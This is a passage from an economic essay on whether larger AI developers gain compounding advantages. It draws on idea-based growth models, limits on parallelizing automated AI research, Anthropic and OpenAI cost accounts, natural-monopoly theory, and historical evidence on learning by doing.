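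Human history offers a loose precedent. More people had more ideas about farming, better farming fed more people, and the population grew faster. By Forethought's rough figures, the population took 1,100 years to grow from 200 million to 400 million, but only 40 years to grow from 3.2 billion to 6.4 billion. Jones also cites a 1993 study by Michael Kremer, which found that growth sped up as the population grew over thousands of years. Research effort in that period depended on output, much as it would in an enterprise whose AI systems did its research. In the later twentieth century, higher output no longer led to correspondingly larger families, and growth in the United States stayed roughly steady.

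The assumption that R rises in step with A is strong. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two kinds of progress that A combines. Efficiency gains let the same chips run more AI researchers, so they have the same effect as population growth in Jones's model. Capability gains let AI take over more kinds of research task, but they can't sustain exponential growth alone because the number of AI researchers stays fixed. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that only humans can do eventually limit growth.

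Automated research still matters when r is below 1, because developers also keep buying chips. If the number of chips grows at a rate n and research effort is proportional to the number of chips, ideas grow at r × n in the long run. If better ideas also increase the number of AI researchers per chip, the long-run rate is r × n / (1 − r). With an r of 0.5, this feedback doubles the long-run growth rate of ideas from n/2 to n, but growth does not keep accelerating.

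The feedback also increases the advantage of having more chips. The table compares two developers with fixed numbers of chips, one with twice as many as the other, again assuming that neither learns from the other. It gives the ratio of the larger developer's ideas to the smaller's in the long run.

| r | Research effort proportional to chips | Research effort proportional to chips × ideas |
|---|---|---|
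| 0.3 | 1.23 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 2.00 |
| 0.7 | 1.62 | 5.04 |
| 1 | 2.00 | No limit |

If r is 1 and AI does the research, Romer's original result holds again. Each developer's ideas grow at a constant rate, the larger one's rate is permanently higher, and its lead widens without limit. If r is above 1, the larger developer's growth also accelerates sooner. If r is below 1, the larger developer has increasing returns to scale, but its lead in ideas approaches a limit. The lead may take a very long time to get near that limit if r is close to 1.

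The assumption that neither developer learns from the other matters as much as r. In Jones's model, everyone shares one stock of ideas. Because ideas cross borders, he argues, a country's income isn't closely tied to the size of its own population, so Germany needn't be richer than Luxembourg just because it has more people. The same applies to companies. As with the shared disk-drive design, if a rival had all of a larger developer's discoveries, the larger developer would be ahead only by its extra chips, whatever the value of r.

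These equations also treat AI research as a single field. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the threshold to several research sectors that speed each other up.

### Whether research can be divided

A more basic problem with the term R^λ is that, whatever the value of λ, each further doubling of research effort speeds up discovery by the same proportion. With a λ of 0.5, a million times as many researchers would make progress a thousand times as fast and finish a year's work in under nine hours.

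In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) considers this implausible. Like the second team of disk-drive engineers, researchers who repeat a discovery add almost nothing. Extra researchers therefore help only if they can work on different parts of a problem at once and then combine the results.

Trammell gives the example of a factory that makes robots and wants to make them more cheaply. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double its productivity in ten minutes. They would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them run many tests at once, so the factory could make use of more engineers.

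He calls such tools and methods parallelization technology, meaning whatever lets people or AI systems divide research, coordinate it and combine the results. Another of his examples is Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents so that one project can use more computing at once. In his model, effective research effort is limited by raw research inputs or by parallelization technology, whichever is scarcer, so researchers beyond the number that current technology can coordinate add nothing.

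He distinguishes three cases for automated research in which r is above 1:

- Parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research inputs. The usual result holds, and growth accelerates.
- It improves more slowly than research inputs but faster than the technological frontier. Growth still accelerates, but less sharply.
- It improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth. Automation may then raise the growth rate, but growth doesn't keep accelerating.

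A small extension of the earlier example shows how this changes the threshold. Suppose that for every one per cent rise in A, parallelization technology improves by p per cent, while research inputs rise by one per cent. If p is below 1, the number of researchers eventually exceeds what the technology can coordinate, and effective research effort then grows only as fast as A^p. The growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(pλ − β), so acceleration requires p × r to be above 1. With a λ of 1 and an r of 2, the doubling times are as follows:

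| p | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |
| 0.75 | 12 months | 10.1 months | 8.5 months | 7.1 months |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |

In this notation, outpacing the frontier means improving faster than research gets harder. When r is 2, this requires p to be above 0.5. If p is lower, growth fades even though r is well above 1.

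An r above 1 is therefore still necessary for self-sustaining acceleration in this model, but no longer sufficient. Past data alone can't settle the question. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than difficulty in coordinating them. If so, the historical record shows what happened when researchers were scarce, but provides very little evidence about p. He concludes only that hardly anyone has studied the limit, not that it will prevent or even delay an explosion.

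He sees two obstacles to dividing up AI research. The first is that some steps in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments to run at the same time, but shortening a single experiment takes better technology, such as faster chips. The second is coordination, because a million AI researchers are useful only if they make different plans, learn from each other's results and divide themselves sensibly among the promising directions.

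AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, because a new copy can start with everything that existing copies know. Trammell expects this could bring a large one-time increase in the number of researchers who can usefully work together. That number would still have a limit, which a population of AI researchers could reach if it grew fast enough.

Trammell also mentions ways automation could speed up research without adding researchers. AI systems may develop better judgement about which experiments to run, and presumably they won't leave a company to found a competitor. One weakness for now is that copies of the same model tend to share the same biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects that developers will eventually be able to make their AI teams more varied.

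The ceiling could remove much of a larger developer's advantage in research. If two developers have the same parallelization technology and both have more AI researchers than they can coordinate, the one with twice the chips doesn't make discoveries any faster. It can still use the extra chips to serve twice as many customers, so doubling its chips would only double its output. A developer with better coordination methods would progress faster, even with fewer chips.

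Trammell proposes an experiment to find the ceiling. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and measure how much progress each group made in a fixed time. At some size, additional agents would mostly repeat each other's work or get in each other's way. Running the test again with better coordination tools would show how much that size can change. It would be hard to separate the effects of crowding and rising difficulty, since a group that makes more progress reaches the harder problems sooner.

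## Cost accounts: fixed costs and the size of a developer

A company's accounts show how much it spends on research, which is a fixed cost, and how much on production. These figures are another way to estimate what a developer gains from its size, one that doesn't depend on assumptions about how hard ideas are to find.

### Average cost and scale elasticity

Suppose a product costs F to develop and each unit costs c to make. (Both letters had other meanings in earlier formulas.) A company that makes q units spends F + cq in total, so:

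average cost = F/q + c

If the company's budget rises by 1 per cent, it doesn't have to develop the product again and can spend all the extra money on making more units. Its output therefore rises by more than 1 per cent:

scale elasticity = (F + cq) / (cq) = 1 + F/(cq)

The table uses an F of 100 and a c of 1.

| Budget | Units | Average cost | Scale elasticity | Output after doubling the budget |
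|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 times |
| 400 | 300 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 2.33 times |
| 800 | 700 | 1.14 | 1.14 | 2.14 times |
| 1,600 | 1,500 | 1.07 | 1.07 | 2.07 times |

As with Jones's antibiotic, the advantage fades with size: the first doubling triples output, but the last does little more than double it.

This effect overlaps with Romer's theorem, because a design is a fixed cost. The company with a budget of 200 spends 100 on its design and 100 on making 100 units. If its budget doubles, it can keep the design and make 300 units, or it can spend 200 on a better design and 200 on making 200 units. If the new design is 50 per cent better, as in Romer's disk-drive example, those 200 units are worth 300 of the old ones, so the company gains the same amount either way. It can't have both gains, because it has only 400 to spend.

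The overlap can be exact. If output is proportional to the stock of ideas, a company gets the most from its budget by spending r times as much on research as on production, where r is the return to research. F/(cq) then equals r, and the cost formula gives an elasticity of 1 + r, the same as in the growth models. Adding the two effects would give 1 + 2r, which counts the same gain twice.

### What developers spend on research and on users

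Anthropic's filing is the most detailed recent account of a large AI developer's costs. Tom's Hardware used it to estimate how the company divides its spending on computing:

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion | 14 times |
| Computing to serve paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | 2.3 times |
| Computing for free users (at most) | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion | 5.4 times |
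| Computing for training, research and internal use (at least) | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | 4.9 times |

If we treat the last row as F and the cost of serving paying customers as cq, F/(cq) was about 2.5 in the first half of 2026, which gives a scale elasticity of 3.5. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024 and $1.8 billion on running models for users, which implies a similar elasticity of 3.8.

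These numbers depend heavily on which costs count as marginal. Including the cost of serving Anthropic's free users lowers its elasticity to about 3.0. Sales and marketing costs, which include the fees of cloud companies that resell Claude, rose to 19 per cent of revenue in the first half of 2026 from 10 per cent a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon*. If all of that counts as marginal, alongside the cost of serving paying customers, the elasticity is about 2.1.

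The OpenAI estimate has its own weaknesses. It comes from press reports about documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so its figures for the last quarter were projections. The documents spread part of the research spending over multiple years, and Epoch AI assumed the period was two years. The estimate also presumably leaves out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products.

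A more serious problem is that the formula assumes a developer could hold its research budget constant while it grew. The ratio of research spending to the cost of serving customers, F/(cq), would then fall as sales rose. At Anthropic it roughly doubled in a year, from 1.2 to 2.5, because research spending grew faster. A shortage of chips may explain some of this increase, since Anthropic could not serve all the demand it had. But an elasticity of 3.5 would apply only if Anthropic froze its research budget and spent every additional dollar on serving customers.

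### Why revenue is a poor measure of output

Anthropic's revenue rose 14-fold while the cost of serving paying customers rose 2.3-fold. These figures don't by themselves establish large returns to scale, because revenue depends on prices as well as on how much work the models do. A company that doubled its prices without losing customers would double its revenue without producing more.

Anthropic buys much of its computing 12 to 18 months ahead, and Tom's Hardware reports that the amount available in each period didn't vary with demand. When demand surged, revenue per dollar of computing rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Some of that increase came from selling more of the capacity Anthropic already had.

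In the next quarter the ratio fell. Revenue grew by 47 per cent to $17.0 billion, but operating expenses grew by 65 per cent to $17.5 billion (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The investment research firm Sacra puts spending on computing at $9.86 billion and revenue per dollar of computing at $1.72. Anthropic blamed its operating loss of $567 million mainly on $5.0 billion of computing that it rented at short notice, at much higher prices than under its multi-year contracts, and on $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

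So c can rise when a company grows faster than its suppliers can deliver, although the formula treats it as constant. Anthropic expects its own dedicated infrastructure to replace the expensive short-term capacity, and it has signed commitments of about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. A smaller developer could hardly commit that much, so a larger one may get cheaper chips. But a discount only shifts money from the supplier to the developer and doesn't increase the amount of work each chip does.

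Long contracts also turn computing from a marginal cost into a fixed one. Anthropic owes Google and Amazon minimum payments whether or not it uses the computing. If its sales fell, it would spread those payments over fewer customers, and its average cost would rise.

Cost per token can miss gains in efficiency. If a new model solves a problem with half as many tokens at the same cost per token, each solution costs half as much. Neither cost nor revenue measures capability, since a company can earn the same amount from a million routine emails as from one difficult engineering project.

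Accounts are an even worse guide to power. When Anthropic's staff use Claude for research, the company records the cost of the chips but no sale, even if that work strengthens its future position more than anything it sells. If a developer kept its strongest model entirely for itself, its accounts would show a large expense and no product.

### How much of the fixed cost goes to the final model

The final training run for a released model accounts for a small part of research spending. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's final training runs took about $500 million of the $5 billion it spent on research in 2024. Most of the rest went on experiments, generating training data, basic research and unreleased models.

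The $500 million estimate is uncertain. For GPT-4.5, one of the largest models it includes, Epoch AI assumed that 40,000 to 100,000 chips ran for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. The run would cost about $130 million if all the low values are right and about $1.2 billion if all the high values are.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, repeated the exercise for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of each final training run from the number of arithmetic operations it took and from assumptions about chip prices and how fully developers use their chips.

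| Developer | Period of spending | Computing for research and training | Share on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Excluding its video models lowers MiniMax's share to about 12 per cent, with a range of 6 to 24 per cent. This understates the true share because Denain and Wu could not also exclude the research behind those models. The table compares spending. Experiments account for a smaller share of calculations than of spending because they leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

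No comparable figure for Anthropic is available, because the $5.93 billion combines final runs with experiments and internal use. As of September 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* still listed how developers divide their research budgets as one of the biggest unknowns in the field.

The division matters because rivals can avoid some of the exploration, skipping many failed experiments if they already know which ideas work. They can learn this from publications and rumours, by studying another developer's model, or by training on that model's answers. Denain and Wu mention Anthropic's claim that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude.

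Suppose a leader pays a fixed cost of 100, and a follower can build an equally good product for a fixed cost of 20. If both have a marginal cost of 1, the leader needs to sell 400 units to bring its average cost down to 1.25. The follower would reach the same average cost with 80 units, so it would have no cost disadvantage with a fifth of the leader's sales.

Nobody has measured how much followers save. If they skip experiments, final training runs should take a larger share of their research spending. MiniMax fits that prediction and Z.ai doesn't, but Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question. OpenAI spent 23 times as much as Z.ai and 35 times as much as MiniMax, but the companies built different models, so these ratios don't measure the savings from copying.

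### Natural monopoly and Sutton's reply

Economists call a market a natural monopoly if one company can supply all of it more cheaply than two or more could. The market for any product with a fixed cost and a constant marginal cost meets this definition, because a second supplier would have to pay the fixed cost too.

How much this matters depends on the size of the market. With an F of 100 and a c of 1, one company must spend 200 to supply 100 units, while two companies must spend 300 between them, or 50 per cent more. For 1,500 units, one company must spend 1,600 and two must spend 1,700, or 6 per cent more. If the fixed cost stays the same, a growing market can therefore support more companies at little extra cost.

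In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), the economist John Sutton explained why this often doesn't happen. He separated fixed costs that technology determines, such as the cost of the smallest efficient factory, from those that companies choose, such as advertising and research. When a market grows, companies have more to gain from attracting customers, so they spend more on improving or promoting their products. Rivals have to match this spending or lose sales.

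Suppose each company has a fixed cost of 100, and every unit sells for 0.5 more than it costs to make. A market of 1,000 units brings in 500 above marginal cost, enough to cover the fixed costs of five companies. If the market grows to 10,000 units and nothing else changes, it can support fifty. But if competition pushes each company to spend more on research, raising its fixed cost to 1,000, the larger market can still support only five.

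Sutton tested the idea on twenty food and drink industries in six countries. Larger markets could support many suppliers in industries with little advertising, such as salt and sugar, but in industries that advertised heavily, a few companies kept a large share however big the market became. His theory predicts a minimum level of concentration, which can still leave room for several rivals. In earlier work with Avner Shaked, he had shown that the result depends on quality improvements mainly raising fixed costs. If better products also cost much more per unit to make, some customers will prefer worse and cheaper ones. AI models only partly satisfy this condition, because longer reasoning raises the cost of each answer.

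Developers' spending resembles the escalation Sutton described. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, by Epoch AI's estimate. Anthropic spent about five times as much on computing for research, training and internal use in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier. But its revenue grew much faster, so this fixed cost fell from about 103 per cent of revenue to 36 per cent. One year of unusually fast growth is not enough to show whether research spending will eventually catch up with revenue.

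On Anthropic's figures, a rival that repeated all of Anthropic's research and served half its customers would raise the combined computing bill by about 71 per cent. But the rival's research wouldn't be pure waste, because it would probably try different ideas, and some of them might be better.

### When models last only months

Traditional software companies often sell a program for years after they write it. But Anthropic earned over 80 per cent of its third-quarter revenue from models it had released within the previous six months. *Anthropic's S-1*, by the finance newsletter OnlyCFO, takes this figure from the filing. Development is therefore closer to a recurring cost. Anthropic kept about 85 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 after paying to serve its customers. OnlyCFO calculates that this margin would drop to about 55.5 per cent if half of research and development counted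 as a cost of those sales. It chose one half arbitrarily, to show how sensitive the margin is.

Rapid replacement strengthens the cost advantage of size. For example, two companies might each spend 100 to develop a product with a marginal cost of 1, with the larger selling 50 units a month and the smaller 25.

| Life of the product | Larger company's average cost | Smaller company's average cost | Smaller company's disadvantage |
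|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.08 | 1.17 | 8% |
| 6 months | 1.33 | 1.67 | 25% |

When models are replaced sooner, each round of development has fewer sales to cover it, which hurts the smaller company more. But frequent replacement gives customers more chances to switch. If the smaller company releases the better model next time and wins the larger share of sales, it gets the cost advantage for that round.

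A developer with an old model has difficulty keeping its customers. In a review of its 2025 findings, Epoch AI notes that models small enough to run on a personal computer trail the best ones by less than a year. It concludes that developers have to keep improving their models or compete in other ways, such as better integration with customers' software.

Price reductions and discounts also took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters, or about 5 per cent of second-quarter sales. Anthropic says that a task costs about 40 per cent less with its Opus 5.5 model than with Opus 5, because of a lower price and better efficiency, and that the company preserved its margins.

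A small developer can keep the same percentage margin and still struggle to cover its fixed costs as prices fall. If a unit sells for 3 and costs 1 to make, a company covers a fixed cost of 100 after 50 sales. If price and marginal cost both halve, the percentage margin is the same, but each unit contributes 1 instead of 2, so the company needs 100 sales. Cheaper AI therefore raises the number of sales a developer needs, unless its research gets cheaper too.

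### The case for concentration

In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek argued that the market for the most capable AI models tends towards natural monopoly. They developed the case further in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), starting from the cost advantage of the developer with the most users. A general model can also work for programmers, lawyers and many other customers, which spreads the training cost over several markets. A newcomer needs computing, data and skilled researchers, all of which are scarce.

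Korinek and Vipra acknowledged that the leading developers were competing fiercely. They worried that the market might later tip towards one company, or that companies that also own chips, data centres or popular software might use those assets to favour their own models.

Anthropic's accounts give that second concern some support. Almost half its revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the cloud businesses of Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, all of which also develop AI models. Alphabet's Google is also a major supplier of Anthropic's computing, under a commitment that has grown to about $121.3 billion. A developer that needs its rivals' chips and sales channels has to share some of its gains with them, however low its average cost is.

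But suppliers don't always keep their resources for themselves. SpaceX, which has its own AI models, now rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google. And some customers are large enough to become suppliers. Meta and Microsoft spent billions of dollars on Anthropic's models and are now pushing their staff to use in-house tools. A company with that much internal demand can spread the cost of a model over its own use, even if it has no outside customers.

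## Production records: learning by doing

A company may get better at something by doing it many times. Economists call this learning by doing. A larger producer gains experience faster, so if experience lowers costs, it has an advantage beyond spreading fixed costs over more output.

### Wright's aeroplanes

In 1936 T. P. Wright, director of engineering at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, plotted the cost of aeroplanes against their number in the production sequence. On logarithmic scales his graphs looked like straight lines, which corresponds to this formula:

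unit cost = cost of the first unit × (cumulative output)^(−b)

Cumulative output is everything the producer has made so far. Each time it doubles, unit cost falls by the same percentage, called the learning rate. Economists call this pattern an experience curve. If the exponent b is 0.32, the learning rate is 20 per cent, because 2^(−0.32) is 0.8. *Profit from the Learning Curve* (Hirschmann, 1964) reports that in the aircraft industry the eighth plane takes 80 per cent as much labour as the fourth, and the hundredth 80 per cent as much as the fiftieth.

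Wright had little data. Mishina's *Learning by New Experiences* reports that one of Wright's cases covered fewer than 150 aircraft and another fewer than 40. The 1967 thesis *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses* points out that his hypothesis concerned the average labour cost of all the aircraft built so far. Later writers often apply the formula to the latest aircraft instead. Both versions give the same percentage fall per doubling, but when the exponent b is 0.32, the labour cost of the latest aircraft is eventually about a third below the average.

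Suppose a factory builds 10 aircraft a month, its first aircraft takes 100,000 hours of labour, and the learning rate is 20 per cent.

| End of month | Aircraft built so far | Hours for the latest aircraft | Time until the next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 47,700 | 1 month |
| 2 | 20 | 38,100 | 2 months |
| 4 | 40 | 30,500 | 4 months |
| 8 | 80 | 24,400 | 8 months |
| 16 | 160 | 19,500 | 16 months |
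| 32 | 320 | 15,600 | 32 months |

At a steady rate of output, each doubling of cumulative output takes twice as long as the last. The factory cuts its unit costs by 20 per cent in its second month, but after month 32 it takes another 32 months to cut them by a further 20 per cent. Costs keep falling at a constant annual rate only if output grows exponentially.

Experience of this kind gives a producer increasing returns. Total spending on the first N units is roughly proportional to N^(1 − b), so the scale elasticity is 1/(1 − b), or about 1.47 with a 20 per cent learning rate. If each producer learns only from its own production, one that spends twice as much as another from the start gets about 2.8 times the output.

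But Wright's graphs don't show that people were learning. Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, notes that Wright took care not to call his result a learning curve, and that only one of his explanations clearly involves learning by the organisation. Wright did mention workmen becoming more proficient. He also mentioned spreading machine set-up time over more aircraft, which is a fixed-cost effect, and using tooling, which a company has to buy, so that less skilled people could do the work. Mishina compares Wright's list with Adam Smith's account of a pin factory and finds almost the same causes, which Smith had attributed to the scale of production.

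### When learning is private

Kenneth Arrow built learning by doing into a theory of growth in 1962. In his model, as Romer describes it, knowledge rises in the same proportion as the stock of machines, and every firm can use all of that knowledge. So a firm that buys machines unintentionally makes every other firm slightly more productive.

Romer found this unsatisfying because Arrow's model assumes a fixed proportion between machines and knowledge without explaining it. Knowledge in the model is an unintended by-product, so a firm can't learn more from the same machines by paying engineers to study its mistakes. The model also fails if firms can keep even part of what they learn secret, because Dasgupta and Stiglitz showed in 1988 that an industry then can't consist of many price-taking firms.

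An example shows why private learning favours one producer. Two firms make the same product with a learning rate of 20 per cent. One has made 200 units and the other 100, so the first firm's unit cost is 80 when the second's is 100. If buyers always choose the cheaper offer, the first firm can charge 95, win every sale and still make a profit. Its costs then keep falling, while its rival gains no more experience.

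Because products differ, customers usually don't all switch to the cheaper firm at once. Suppose one firm has twice its rival's experience, and each sets its price in proportion to its cost, so that the more experienced firm is 20 per cent cheaper. If sales respond with an elasticity of 2, the cheaper firm sells 1.56 times as much as its rival. That is less than its 2-to-1 lead in experience, so the lead shrinks. If the elasticity is 5, it sells about three times as much, and the lead widens. The lead widens whenever the elasticity is above 1/b, which is about 3.1 for a learning rate of 20 per cent and about 4.3 for a rate of 15 per cent.

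Hax (1982) uses that second rate to illustrate the experience curve, which the Boston Consulting Group promoted as a guide to company strategy. A company that expects a steep curve has a reason to sell below cost at first, because early sales give it experience that its rivals lack. Selling below cost makes sense only if the company's own output causes its costs to fall.

### Practice or new machinery

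During the Second World War, American shipyards built large numbers of a standard cargo vessel, the Liberty ship, and the labour needed per ship dropped sharply. Leonard Rapping attributed the drop to learning from experience in a 1965 study. Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, used wartime records in the National Archives to collect data that earlier researchers lacked on the yards' investment in equipment and the quality of the ships.

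Accounting for equipment substantially changed the estimated learning rates. According to *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020), the result showed that learning by doing had been greatly overestimated, because most of the improvement in labour productivity came from more capital. A yard that installs better equipment while building its first fifty ships will show a convincing experience curve even if its workers learn nothing. Some of the measured productivity gain also came at the expense of quality.

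Mishina did a similar analysis of B-17 bomber production at Boeing's main plant in Seattle. The five aircraft delivered in September 1941 took an average of 142,837 hours of direct labour each. By August 1944 the figure was 15,316. Fitting the usual formula to 40 months of data gives a learning rate of 27.9 per cent, and the formula appears to explain over 90 per cent of the variation. But in one of Mishina's regressions with further variables, the effect of cumulative output drops to less than 4 per cent per doubling, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

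The end of the programme is also hard to reconcile with the formula. Boeing delivered a record 362 bombers in March 1944 and then began to convert the plant to a newer model. By December the labour per aircraft had risen to 21,357 hours, although cumulative output had kept growing. At Ford, by contrast, output of the M-20 armoured car reached 400 a month in September 1943 and dropped dramatically by the following spring, yet the hours per vehicle continued to fall more or less steadily. Lafond and colleagues report that Mishina's rejection of cumulative output doesn't hold across their much larger set of wartime products.

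Jovanovic (1995) points out that much apparent learning results from costly investments made when a process is new, such as training workers, assigning extra engineers and getting new equipment to run properly. The benefits look like the effects of practice because they arrive later, as output accumulates. Jovanovic still concludes from the many examples and experiments that learning by doing matters a lot.

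Learning in chip factories also takes deliberate work. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* attributes the learning curve to activities that firms undertake to raise the share of working chips, rather than to production volume alone. Two firms with the same output can therefore learn different amounts.

### How much rivals learn

The best-known evidence on who benefits from experience comes from memory chips. Irwin and Klenow's *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (1994) uses quarterly shipments from 1974 to 1992 for seven generations of a common type of memory chip, covering all the firms that sold it on the open market. Early in a generation, a maker may have to throw away as much as 90 per cent of its chips because they don't work. With experience, the failure rate can fall below 10 per cent, so the same production yields about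 nine times as many working chips.

Irwin and Klenow found an average learning rate of 20 per cent. A firm learned three times as much from one more unit of its own output as from one more unit of another firm's. Firms learned as much from foreign firms as from domestic ones, and Japanese firms learned no faster than others, contrary to a common view in American trade policy at the time.

Spillovers on this scale would greatly reduce the advantage of size. Take two firms that have made 100 and 50 units. If each learned only from its own production, the larger firm's costs would be 20 per cent lower. If a rival's unit counts for a third as much as a firm's own, the larger firm has the equivalent of 117 units of experience and the smaller has 83, so the cost difference is only 10 per cent. If other firms have made another 250 units and both firms can learn from them too, the difference is about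 6 per cent.

The advantage may also disappear when a new product replaces the old one. Irwin and Klenow found that experience with one generation of chip helped with the next in only two of seven cases, and only weakly. Gruber (1998), in *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, studied another type of memory chip, the EPROM, and also found that firms learn mainly from their own production, with significant spillovers. But in EPROMs, learning carried over from each generation to the next, which seemed to give established firms an advantage. These results suggest that a newcomer would start each new generation of EPROMs behind the incumbents, but would start almost level with them in the chip Irwin and Klenow studied.

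### Forgetting, and where the knowledge is kept

The benefits of experience can also fade. Benkard, in *Learning and Forgetting*, examined data on commercial aircraft production and rejected the simple theory that unit cost must fall as cumulative output rises. A model in which experience loses value over time fitted the data much better. Only part of the experience gained on one version of an aircraft carried over to the next.

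Forgetting makes it easier for newcomers to catch up. Suppose an incumbent has produced at a steady rate for ten years when a rival enters and produces at the same rate. Five years later, the incumbent has three times the rival's cumulative output, and with a learning rate of 20 per cent its costs are 30 per cent lower than the rival's. If both firms lose 30 per cent of their experience each year, the incumbent has only 1.2 times the rival's remaining experience, and its costs are 6 per cent lower.

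Researchers dispute how much organisations forget. The Liberty shipyards were a standard example of rapid forgetting until *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (Thompson, 2007) re-estimated the rate, using original records to account for changes in what the yards were building. The new estimates were much smaller than earlier ones and possibly zero. Firms that switch products can look as if they have forgotten how to make the old one.

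Forgetting presumably depends on where an organisation keeps its knowledge. Steven Levitt, John List and Chad Syverson studied a car plant that makes nearly 200,000 cars a year. According to *Learning by Doing* (2012), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, average defect rates halved with each tenfold increase in cumulative production. That is a fall of about 19 per cent per doubling, close to the learning rate for memory chips, although it measures quality rather than cost.

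Workers were important in discovering problems, but Levitt, List and Syverson concluded that most of the knowledge did not stay with them. What one shift learned also reached workers on another. The plant had systems for measuring and improving productivity, so it could keep a solution after the person who found it had left. IBM also shared knowledge between factories. Irwin and Klenow quote its engineers, who described comparing the results of a German and an American chip plant in detail and quickly adopting improvements from either one in the other.

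### Experience or the passage of time

A falling price series is not proof of learning by doing, even when it fits an experience curve perfectly. Suppose a firm learns nothing, but its costs fall by 10 per cent a year because its suppliers improve their materials. Its sales would grow by 20 per cent a year at a constant price, but it lowers its price in line with its costs. If the price elasticity of demand is 1, output grows by a third each year and cumulative output doubles about every 2.4 years, during which costs fall by 22 per cent. Plotting cost against cumulative output would therefore give a false learning rate of 22 per cent.

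William Nordhaus published a general version of this argument in 2014, which Lafond and colleagues set out. If output grows exponentially, the exponent that a researcher measures is

measured b = (a + b × d) / (a × e + d)

where a is the rate at which costs fall for reasons other than experience, d is the growth of demand at an unchanged price, and e is the elasticity of demand. The measured b equals the true one if a is zero. Otherwise it also depends on demand, which has nothing to do with how fast anyone learns.

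Weak evidence of this kind was once influential. Irwin and Klenow traced the widely accepted learning rate of 28 per cent for computer chips to an often-cited 1983 government report, which had taken it from a 1974 article in *Business Week* and a 1979 Commerce Department study. The department had compared average prices with cumulative output from 1964 to 1975, using data from a Morgan Stanley newsletter, without controlling for anything else.

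Including the passage of time as a separate cause doesn't solve this problem when output grows exponentially. The logarithm of cumulative output then rises almost linearly with time, so the two effects can't be separated statistically.

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer chose to study American military production in the Second World War because output did not grow steadily and buyers did not respond much to price. Defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942. A War Department board wrote in 1943 that "the criterion is not low costs but victory". The forces' demand for equipment rose quickly, then levelled off and fell, for reasons that had more to do with the fighting than with the cost of weapons.

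They assembled three sets of data. The last column of the table shows the scale elasticity calculated by formula from their estimates, assuming each producer started with no experience and learned only from its own.

| Data | Fall per doubling of experience | Share of the total fall due to time | Output from twice the spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour per unit, 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 14% | 33% | 2.4 times |
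| Unit cost, 523 military products | 4% | 60% | 2.1 times |
| Contract prices, 7 branches of the War Department | 7% | 54% | 2.2 times |

Without the time trend, the first set of data gives the familiar learning rate of 20 per cent under one standard method. When the trend is included, experience and time are about equally important across the three sets. Experience therefore lowered costs, but on the broader measures the advantage to a larger producer is small. Military clothing and similar goods, which manufacturers had made in quantity before the war, became more expensive, and Lafond and colleagues left them out of the contract-price estimate.

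The result for labour is the most secure, though it comes mainly from aircraft, an industry that was improving quickly. The contract-price estimate is not statistically significant, and the effect of experience disappears when the regression includes a separate time trend for each branch. Lafond and colleagues also had no product-level data on research or machinery. Their measure of experience includes anything that rises with a product's output, so the estimates may still overstate what firms learned from practice alone.

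They also found that, after allowing for experience and time, producing more units in a given month made almost no difference to unit cost. This is consistent with the constant returns to scale that the replication argument predicts for rival inputs. A larger factory benefited from what it had already made, but its current size gave it no clear advantage.

### Learning from the users of AI

An AI developer can learn from experience in at least two ways. Its engineers may learn to run a model on fewer chips, much as Boeing learned to build a bomber with less labour. The developer can also see where the model fails when users correct an answer, abandon a task or report a mistake, and it can use records of these failures to train the next version.

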